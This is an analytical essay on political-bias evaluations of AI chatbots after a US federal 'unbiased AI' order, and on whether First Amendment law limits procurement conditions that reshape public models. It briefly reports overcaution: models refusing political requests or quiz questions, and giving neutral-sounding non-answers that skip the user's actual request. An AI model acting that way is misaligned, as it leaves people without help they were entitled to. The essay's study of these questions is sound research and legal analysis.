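Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides on 150 topics. One request might ask a model to argue that the United States should limit carbon dioxide from power plants, and the other might ask it to argue the opposite. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness. The test also recorded refusals and how often the model acknowledged opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses.

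| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The two models differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether a polite non-answer counts as bias. Anthropic also found that Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, far more than Meta had reported, though the two companies used different questions.

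Anthropic tested Claude with its public app's system prompt, which it had recently updated with instructions on political balance. It tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts. The scores therefore reflect both the models' weights and their settings, and may not hold for API customers, who do not have to follow Anthropic's standards on political balance.

Anthropic said it wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. It had trained its models to have traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, including answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. It had also reported on political bias for each new model since February 2025.

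Journalists noticed the timing of Anthropic's November post. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that the budget office's guidance on the order was due a week later, and Fortune (2025) linked the post to the administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic may well have had federal buyers in mind when it published the post, but it had started the training more than a year earlier.

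### What later tests found

Anthropic's own scores have changed little. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The system card for Opus 4.8, however, reports that the model was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. The card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), has a section on political bias, and its summary describes the model's results on bias and integrity as comparable to those of Opus 4.8.

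Outside researchers have reported less favourable results. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to praise and to criticise matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. One score measured whether a model framed both subjects in the same way, and another measured how fully it answered. The table shows the average of the two scores for models on sale in August 2025, just after the order, and for the latest models the researchers tested. Higher scores are better.

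| Developer | On sale in August 2025 | Latest model tested | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 64.7% | GPT-5.5: 57.2% | −7.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 44.4% | Claude Opus 4.7: 51.8% | +7.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 62.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 56.6% | −6.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 50.5% | Grok 4.3: 48.4% | −2.1 |

Three of these four scores fell. All four should have risen if the neutrality rules had pushed every vendor towards treating the two sides more consistently. GPT-5.5 graded all the answers, including its own, but the researchers found broadly similar rankings for the latest models with three other graders.

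Raising the low scores does not seem technically hard. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model on about 1,000 prompts and raised its average score from 36.3% to 78.3%, above every leading model they tested. A developer determined to pass a federal bias test could probably improve its results quickly, at least if it knew how the agency would score them. The researchers also tried Anthropic's neutrality prompt on Claude models. It made the framing more consistent but the answers less helpful, and the average score hardly changed. An agency that relied on a similar prompt might get answers that are less slanted but more evasive.

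The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026, nearly a year after the order (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper put more than two dozen political questions to each model through its API, asked for answers of no more than 30 words, and recorded which side's arguments appeared. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 7% and presented both sides in the other 93%.

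OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. Thirty words leaves little room, but Gemini's answers still included both sides. The Post and Anthropic also measured different things. A model can score 95% for helping two opponents equally well with their essays and still favour one side when asked a direct question.

Most models also lean left in other studies. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played political scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged about −8, which was not statistically different from zero.

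Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the months after the order, comes closest to a before-and-after test. The researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, using the exact wording from a 2024 study by David Rozado, and compared the results with his. They found no evidence that mainstream chatbots, except Grok, had become meaningfully more conservative in response to the change of government. They also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused far more quiz questions than Sonnet 4 had.

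As that refusal pattern illustrates, a neutrality condition need not move a model to the right. A model that stopped giving its opinion on emissions limits would comply with the order, but a quiz that only places answers between left and right could miss the change. By contrast, in Anthropic's evaluation the same model, Sonnet 4.5, refused slightly less often than Opus 4.1 (3% against 5%). Most of the prompts in that evaluation were requests for help with a task, whereas the quiz questions were about the model's own preferences.

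The companies' evaluations also miss changes in a model's answers that depend on who is asking. Timoneda notes that OpenAI and Anthropic vary the slant of the question but not the identity of the user, and that they score a single reply. In Timoneda's longer conversations about abortion, OpenAI's model accommodated users on both sides, while Claude stated a position to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else.

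### Four explanations

Federal contracts are the weakest explanation for the changes of 2025, because all three companies had started this work before the order. They better explain how OpenAI and Anthropic presented their work. Vought's memo lets agencies ask vendors for the results of bias tests, and a vendor with a published score can submit it. A contract could therefore have led a company to publish such a score without changing any answer the student gets from ChatGPT.

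The differences between vendors are also evidence against a strong contract effect. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all had federal agreements, and the same order applied to new purchases from each of them, yet their shares of left-only answers in the Post's test ranged from 7% to 80%. Anthropic's work in 2026 is further evidence, though modest. In February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but in April the company was still training and testing for even-handedness, with scores almost identical to those of the previous autumn. The evidence is modest because a court had blocked Trump's order by then and Anthropic may have hoped to win back federal customers.

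Political pressure outside any contract fits the timing better, especially for Meta. Conservatives had been attacking "woke" chatbots since Google's image tool embarrassed the company in early 2024. According to Brookings, Mark Zuckerberg apologised in 2025 for "too many mistakes and too much censorship" on Meta's platforms. There was also pressure in the other direction, as Senator Markey's office published letters urging AI companies to fight the order and not become "a pawn" in an effort to eliminate dissent.

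This explanation is hard to separate from the first, because the officials who wrote the purchasing rules also ran much of the public campaign. The difference matters for spillover because a company can satisfy a contract with a government edition, but it can't answer public complaints about ChatGPT that way. If executives were responding to those complaints, they had to change the public model, whether or not a separate government version was available.

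Customers may simply have wanted more balance. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes research, published two months before the order, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* covers the same research and reports that people saw a slant towards the Democrats in o3's answers on 27 topics and no slant on three. The sample was 10,000 Americans, and Andrew Hall of Stanford, one of the researchers, told the Post that they preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's view. On that evidence, a company would gain from moving towards balance whether or not an agency asked for it.

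But what people choose in a survey may differ from what they pay for. Brookings cites other research suggesting that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. Hall was surprised in 2026 that the other leading chatbots had not caught up with Gemini. If neutral answers won many customers, OpenAI would probably have moved further by then.

Earlier commitments best explain why the work continued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would try to make ChatGPT's default version "as neutral as possible", and Anthropic began training its models on political traits in 2024. Neither company needed a new reason to continue in 2025. This doesn't explain why they made the commitments in the first place, which may have been to please customers or quiet critics.

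Political pressure is the most likely main cause of Meta's work, given its timing and Meta's comparison with Grok. Earlier commitments and customer demand are enough to explain what OpenAI and Anthropic did, though political pressure probably affected when and how they announced it. The published evidence does not support a firmer ranking of these causes. Contracts may matter more for models trained since the memo took effect, but the 2026 results show no clear sign of this.

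### Tests that could separate the explanations

| Test | Result that would support spillover | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask dated versions of a model the same questions before and after a condition takes effect | A change larger than the usual difference between releases | Only partly: Brookings and Phan and colleagues compared releases, but not around contract dates |
| Ask the government and public editions the same questions | Both editions change in the same way after an agency's demand | No published results |
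| Compare companies with and without federal contracts | Contractors change and the others do not | No; published tests include both kinds of company but do not track them around a condition |
| Examine internal records | A document that gives a contract term as the reason for changing a shared layer | No published example |

For the first test, researchers would question each version through the API, with no system prompt or with the same one every time. They would need several releases from before the condition to learn how much a company's models normally vary. In Phan and colleagues' results, OpenAI's average fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 43.0% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. With swings of that size, researchers could not detect a five-point change caused by a contract. Developers also retire old models, so someone has to record each version's answers while it is still available.

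*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) covered 12 models and more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days. A similar study could look for changes around 19 October 2026, when GSA's clause became mandatory, by comparing models released before that date with later ones such as Claude Fable 5.2. A model released in November might have been mostly trained before the clause was final, so researchers would also have to follow the next few releases.

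Comparing a federal contractor with a company that has no federal business would help control for causes that affect the whole industry. Suppose, as an invented example, that the contractor's share of left-only answers fell from 60% to 45% after a condition took effect, while the other company's share fell from 58% to 50%. If the second company's eight-point fall reflects the general trend, the contract might explain the remaining seven points of the contractor's fall. Such a company is hard to find because nearly every leading American developer sells to the government or wants to. DeepSeek does not depend on US contracts, but it differs from OpenAI in many other ways, including the political limits it has to observe in China. In the Post's test, which is only a single snapshot, DeepSeek's model gave fewer left-only answers than OpenAI's, the opposite of what one would expect if American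 contracts were pushing models to the right.

Identical answers from the government and public editions would prove little by themselves. The student and the EPA employee would get the same answer on power plants whether the company had changed its shared model for the agency or changed nothing. The comparison becomes useful when combined with the first test, because a change that appeared in both editions soon after an agency's complaint would be much stronger evidence that the company had changed the model for the agency. Someone with lawful access to the government edition would have to run the comparison, using the same model, conversation and search settings in both editions.

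Only internal records could show motive directly. Anthropic's lawsuit made public emails between the company and the Pentagon, but they concerned surveillance and weapons, not political balance. Agencies have been collecting vendors' documents on the Unbiased AI Principles since the memo took effect, and some of those might record what a company changed and why. Even if a product manager had candidly listed a pending federal bid, user complaints and a hostile news story as reasons for a change, readers would still have to judge whether the company would have made it without the bid.

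## Contract conditions and free speech in American law

If researchers traced a change in the student's answers to a federal contract, the next dispute would be whether the Constitution allows it. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, so a statute dictating how chatbots discuss emissions limits with the public would face an immediate challenge. A purchasing condition with the same effect is harder to classify. Hughes (2025), in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, expected the order against "woke AI" to have First Amendment implications, but noted that the government is entitled to send a message through its spending. The Supreme Court's closest precedents concern health grants, public broadcasting, labour disputes and a rubbish collection contract, so a court would have to decide how much of their reasoning applies to a language model.

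### A pledge attached to health grants

In 2003 Congress authorised billions of dollars for organisations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, with two conditions. Groups could not use the money to promote prostitution or its legalisation, and nearly every group that took it had to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several American organisations challenged the second condition. They did not campaign for prostitution, but they feared that adopting such a policy would alienate some host governments, make it harder to work with prostitutes and force them to censor their privately funded discussions.

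In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court voted six to two to strike down the pledge to oppose prostitution. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that specify what Congress wants to pay for from conditions that "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself". The spending ban, which nobody challenged, already kept federal money from funding advocacy of prostitution. The pledge also affected speech outside the programme, because a group could not oppose prostitution while spending federal money and then claim to be neutral in its other activities. The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) summarises the rule that the government has wide latitude over the message inside a federal programme but may not control speech outside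 it.

Roberts admitted that this line is "hardly clear", because officials can define a programme to include almost any condition. Most federal terms on AI, read literally, fall on the permitted side. GSA's drafts, for example, banned ideological judgments only in the EPA employee's answers, not the student's. The White House's AI Action Plan is closer to the pledge, because its wording would let an agency judge a company by products the government was not buying.

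Justice Scalia, in dissent, saw the pledge as a way to pick suitable partners. He argued that every government favours some ideas over others and may hire people who share them. But he also said his principle would not let the government bar a company from defence contracts for refusing to denounce prostitution, because that view has nothing to do with the work. A neutrality term for an agency's own chatbot is plainly relevant to the work, but it is much harder to argue that a demand about what the student reads at home is relevant too.

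### Keeping funded and unfunded speech apart

Two earlier cases depended largely on whether a recipient could separate its federally funded speech from the rest. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred public radio and television stations from broadcasting editorials if they took certain federal grants. Under that law, a station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not broadcast editorials even with private money. The court added that Congress could have let stations set up affiliates to broadcast editorials with non-federal money.

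In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that prohibited staff on government-funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The health organisations running the projects had to keep any abortion-related work physically and financially separate. The majority reasoned that the rules governed the project and left the organisation "unfettered in its other activities".

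A separate deployment could serve the same purpose as the separate project. The EPA's edition would have its own system prompt and filters, and the company could still tell the student whatever it liked. On this reasoning, the condition would stay within the contract, and any spillover would be the company's decision.

If only a change to the shared weights would satisfy the agency, the developer would be in a position more like the station's. Public-sector sales were on course to make up less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in 2026, about the same share as in the court's example. A term that the company could meet only by changing the shared model would also determine the answers received by customers who supplied the other 99%.

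However, the station faced a legal ban, while a developer faces an expense, and *Rust* suggests that courts will tolerate a good deal of expense, since the health organisations had to pay for the separation themselves. There may be a limit, because in an earlier case about lobbying by charities, the court noted that keeping a separate affiliate was not "unduly burdensome". A judge who applied that standard would consider the cost of a government version. A developer would have a good case if it had to repeat its general training, but a poor one if it could comply with a few paragraphs of instructions.

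*Rust* gives the government less support on how conditions affect outsiders. The majority reasoned that patients were no worse off than if Congress had never funded family planning. The student is worse off than if the EPA had bought nothing, because ChatGPT would then have kept giving the old answer. The majority also thought that patients would not mistake a doctor's silence for medical advice, since the programme was limited and the doctor could say that abortion was outside it. But people ask chatbots about everything, and the student has no reason to suspect that a contract shaped one paragraph about power plants.

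A government lawyer could adapt an argument from Justice Rehnquist's dissent in the broadcasting case. Rehnquist wrote that grants pay for salaries, training and equipment, which benefit everything a station broadcasts, including its editorials. A federal contract similarly helps pay for a model that serves everyone. But by that logic, even a very small customer could claim a say over the whole product.

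Allowing separate speech does not make every condition constitutional. The government had allowed the HIV/AIDS groups to work with affiliates that had not taken the pledge, but Roberts thought this did not help. A clearly separate affiliate could not express the group's own beliefs, and a closely linked one would make the group look hypocritical. A neutrality clause is unlikely to cause that problem, because companies already sell different answers from the same model, as xAI apparently did with Grok. A term requiring a company to rewrite its published account of how its models should behave would be more like a pledge, because the company presents that account as its own view.

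### Grants and purchases

Purchases differ from grants in one way that helps the government. Conditions on grants to clinics and broadcast stations affect what private speakers tell the public. When the EPA buys a chatbot, the audience is the agency's own staff, and an agency has obvious authority over the tools its staff use.

It also fails because the pledge and the ban on editorials each bound the whole organisation by their own terms, while a typical AI clause covers only what the agency buys. The student's answers change because the company chooses to comply by changing the shared model, which makes the spillover argument harder to bring to court. A judge would have to decide whether the company had a realistic alternative, and Rozenshtein thinks companies usually do.

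The library computers in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003) come closer to a shared product. Congress had required public libraries to install filtering software if they took federal money for internet access. The Court upheld the condition, and four justices reasoned that libraries could still offer unfiltered access without federal help. The condition had a kind of spillover, because it changed what members of the public could read on a library's machines. But those readers were the people the programme served, and adults could ask a librarian to switch the filter off. The student isn't a party to the EPA's contract and has no one to ask for a similar exception.

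The grant cases also concern conditions that Congress wrote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions*, updated in October 2026, Congress can use such conditions to encourage recipients to change their policies or conduct. The Unbiased AI Principles came from the president, so the government would have to defend them mainly as an exercise of its purchasing authority.

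### When a buyer acts as a regulator

Two Supreme Court cases help show when a government that claims to be buying is in fact regulating. In both, the justices had to decide whether the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions and employers, displaced a state's action. Neither case was about speech, and the tests the justices used do not bind a court hearing a First Amendment claim against a federal agency, but those tests are a sensible guide to the difference between buying and regulating.

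Under a Wisconsin law, the state refused to buy for three years from any company that had broken the National Labor Relations Act three times in five years. It put Gould Inc. on its list in 1982 because of violations at divisions outside the state, all of which Gould had since sold. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the state in *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986). Justice Blackmun called the policy "tantamount to regulation" because its only credible purpose was to deter violations of labour law. A private buyer may boycott lawbreakers, he wrote, but government "occupies a unique position of power in our society". He was also concerned that at least four other states had similar laws, each of which further weakened the federal labour board's control.

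Seven years later, in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), Blackmun again wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court, which found that a Massachusetts agency had acted as an ordinary buyer. The agency had to clean up Boston Harbor, a ten-year job expected to cost $6.1 billion, and it required every contractor to accept a union agreement that ruled out strikes. Blackmun stressed that a private developer might want the same protection and that the requirement covered only one project. Wisconsin, by contrast, had penalised conduct unrelated to a company's work for the state.

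Blackmun also wrote that contractors that did not normally sign such agreements could choose to change how they operated to win the job, or look for customers who did not ask for one. On that view, a developer that retrains its shared model to win a federal contract has made an ordinary business decision, and the effect on other customers does not make the buyer a regulator.

| Federal term or action | What makes it look like buying | What makes it look like regulation |
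|---|---|---|
| GSA's tests of an agency's own deployment | They concern the product delivered, and a private customer could run them too | Many agencies can apply the same tests |
| The order's rule that models be "developed" under the two principles | Training affects the quality of the product | The company did that training for all its customers |
| The AI Action Plan's advice to deal only with developers of objective "systems" | A supplier's general record may predict the quality of its work | It covers products the government is not buying |
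| Hegseth's ban on military suppliers' dealings with Anthropic | Very little | It covered business unrelated to military work |

The state's purpose mattered a great deal in the Wisconsin case, so a challenger would quote remarks such as Kratsios's about "all Americans". The government would cite its fact sheet on accurate public services. Wisconsin had no comparable explanation and conceded that it wanted to deter violations.

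The neutrality rules cover nearly every agency, so they are much less tailored than a requirement for one harbour. But their breadth may not be decisive. In 2002, the D.C. Circuit let stand a presidential order on labour agreements across federal and federally funded construction, and the Justice Department defended that order in a brief from the early 2000s.

### Retaliation and coercion

Government contractors keep some free-speech rights. The Supreme Court's decision in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which FindLaw reproduces, protects existing contractors from losing work in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and criticised its commissioners at meetings and in local newspapers, and in 1991 they voted to end his contract. The protection is modest because a contractor must show that the speech motivated the termination,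 and the government still wins if it would have ended the contract anyway. Judges also give considerable weight to the government's reasonable view of its needs as a customer.

Suppose the EPA's edition passed every test, but the agency dropped the vendor because the vendor's public chatbot had ranked the president badly. The vendor could argue that the EPA had punished it for speech outside the contract. Its claim would be much weaker if the EPA's edition had given the slanted answer, because then the agency would be rejecting a product it disliked. Motive can be hard to establish, as the opposing rulings in Anthropic's case showed. The Supreme Court also left open whether a new bidder can sue. That gap is important because GSA's clause is mandatory for new solicitations and optional for existing contracts.

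Threats are a separate problem, because an official may not coerce a private party into suppressing someone else's speech. The Supreme Court restated this principle in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged banks and insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The justices found that the NRA had plausibly alleged a violation of its rights, according to Axios' *Supreme Court sides with NRA over First Amendment lawsuit* (2024). To identify coercion, courts look at the official's authority, the wording of the communication and how the recipient reacted. Officials may still criticise a viewpoint and try to persuade people, according to Oyez, an online archive of the court's cases.

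Declining to buy a chatbot is not normally a threat in this sense. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was much closer to Vullo's conduct, because it used Anthropic's customers and partners to put pressure on the company. The rule on coercion would also cover an official who threatened a developer with an investigation unless it changed its public chatbot's answers on emissions. The rule offers little protection against spillover when a company guesses what officials want and changes its model in advance, because nobody has made a threat and a judge has no communication to examine.

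Even a good legal argument does not guarantee a remedy. According to an encyclopaedia entry on *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, a federal appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025 because it thought the law had not been clear enough at the time to hold Vullo personally liable.

### The freedom not to sell

The government's best reply is that, as a customer, it may decide what its own chatbots do, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The majority in *Rust* wrote that the Court had never found a First Amendment violation simply because the government offered a choice between accepting funds with conditions and declining them. It added that Congress could fund a body to promote democracy abroad without also funding the promotion of communism and fascism. Roberts accepted the general rule in the HIV/AIDS case, writing that a party who objects to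 a funding condition should normally decline the funds.

Blackmun, dissenting in *Rust*, thought this freedom did not justify conditions that the government chose by viewpoint. His objection applies more to the executive order, which names DEI, than to Vought's memo and GSA's later texts, which do not. An agency that asks for balanced answers on every political subject is harder to accuse of taking sides than one that singles out a set of ideas, although officials still decide what counts as balance.

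The reply is convincing when a company that refuses loses only the contract, but less so when refusal brings further penalties, as it did for Anthropic. The right to decline is also not a complete defence, since the HIV/AIDS groups were free to refuse the money and still won. And it concerns only the company's freedom, while the student, who had no part in the decision to accept the terms, would still get the new answers.

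### Whether a model's output is speech

All these arguments assume that someone is speaking. When ChatGPT writes a paragraph on emissions limits, the speaker could be the company that trained the model, the customer that wrote the system prompt or the user who asked. If the EPA wrote detailed instructions for its own edition, one could fairly call the result the government's speech, and the company would have little ground to object. It is harder to say who is speaking when ChatGPT answers the student.

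The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws restricting how social media platforms remove and rank posts. The majority treated the selection of other people's posts as expression and said a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance. If the First Amendment protects a model's answers in the same way, Congress could hardly impose the neutrality principle on public chatbots by statute. But Justice Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the protection would still apply if a platform left decisions about posts to an AI system.

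Lower courts have begun to deal with chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. Such a ruling would protect the student's interest in the answer, even if the answer was not the company's own expression.

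In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, a March 2026 essay, law student Özden tries to avoid the question of who owns a model's answers by focusing on training. The argument relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding sites with a message she rejected. Anthropic's staff write a long statement of values and then make many judgments about how to train a model on it. Özden considers both activities expression and the weights the finished work. On this view, the government could not compel Anthropic to write and train in values it rejects.

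The Electronic Frontier Foundation and others had made a related argument in Anthropic's case, but based it on the model's outputs. Özden points out that if only the outputs are the company's speech, the government might order a developer to retrain a model, then take the weights and run the model itself. Protecting the training would rule that out.

Özden's essay has a weak point when applied to the dispute that prompted it. It assumes that Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's values, but Judge Lin later found that the disputed policy was purely contractual.

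The essay also makes a distinction that favours federal buyers. In one example, a future law forbids robots to kill people. The manufacturer could comply by adding a software filter or a mechanical safeguard, without changing the robot's trained values, so the law would not compel it to express anything. The same reasoning seems to apply to a neutrality clause that a vendor can meet with a system prompt. On this theory too, the developer has a good claim only if changing settings cannot satisfy the clause and the agency insists on new weights.

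Legal protection for training could also have drawbacks. Judges would have to apply strict scrutiny to any statute dictating which values developers teach their models, and could uphold it only if it was narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Özden accepts that this might block some useful safety laws, but considers a lack of protection worse, because a future Congress could require every model to support the president's policies. If neither training nor output counted as speech, the constitutional part of the spillover argument would largely fail. One could still object that officials had changed the public's answers without a vote, but that objection would be political rather than constitutional.

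### Whether the student could sue

A person suing in federal court must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably fix, a requirement called standing. The Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which five social media users and two states said government officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The court held, six to three, that none of them had standing to seek an order against the officials.

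The users' main difficulty was proving causation. They had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before the platform restricted their posts on it. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts, and had started doing so before the disputed communications. The student would have the same difficulty with ChatGPT, since OpenAI was working on political bias before Trump signed the order.

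A contract is dated and states what the agency wants, so it could be better evidence than the phone calls and emails in *Murthy*. But it would cover only the agency's own edition. The company's decision to change the student's model as well would still look like a third party's independent choice, and courts are reluctant to hold the government responsible for such choices.

The student would then have to show that a court order would help. Some users in *Murthy* argued that platforms were still enforcing policies they had adopted under pressure. The majority replied that platforms were free to keep those policies after the pressure ended, so an order against the officials would probably change nothing. A developer could likewise keep its retrained weights after a judge struck down the clause that prompted the retraining.

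The users in *Murthy* also claimed a right to hear what others would have posted. The majority called this theory "startlingly broad" and required a concrete, specific connection between the listener and the speaker. The student may have a better claim than someone who reads strangers' posts, because a chatbot's reply goes to one person who asked for it and who may be paying for the service. It is uncertain whether a subscription is enough of a connection, and the student would still have to identify an answer that the contract had changed.

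Justia's summary of the public broadcasting case lists an individual listener and viewer among those who sued. However, that person had the support of a company that owned stations, and the challenged statute explicitly banned editorials. The case therefore does not show that a listener could have sued alone over a change that a station had made voluntarily.

A developer could establish standing much more easily, because it knows what the agency demanded and why it changed its model. But it also has the most to lose by suing a customer. Anthropic sued only after the government had cut it off, and a company that had quietly changed its public model to keep a contract would have good commercial reasons to say nothing.
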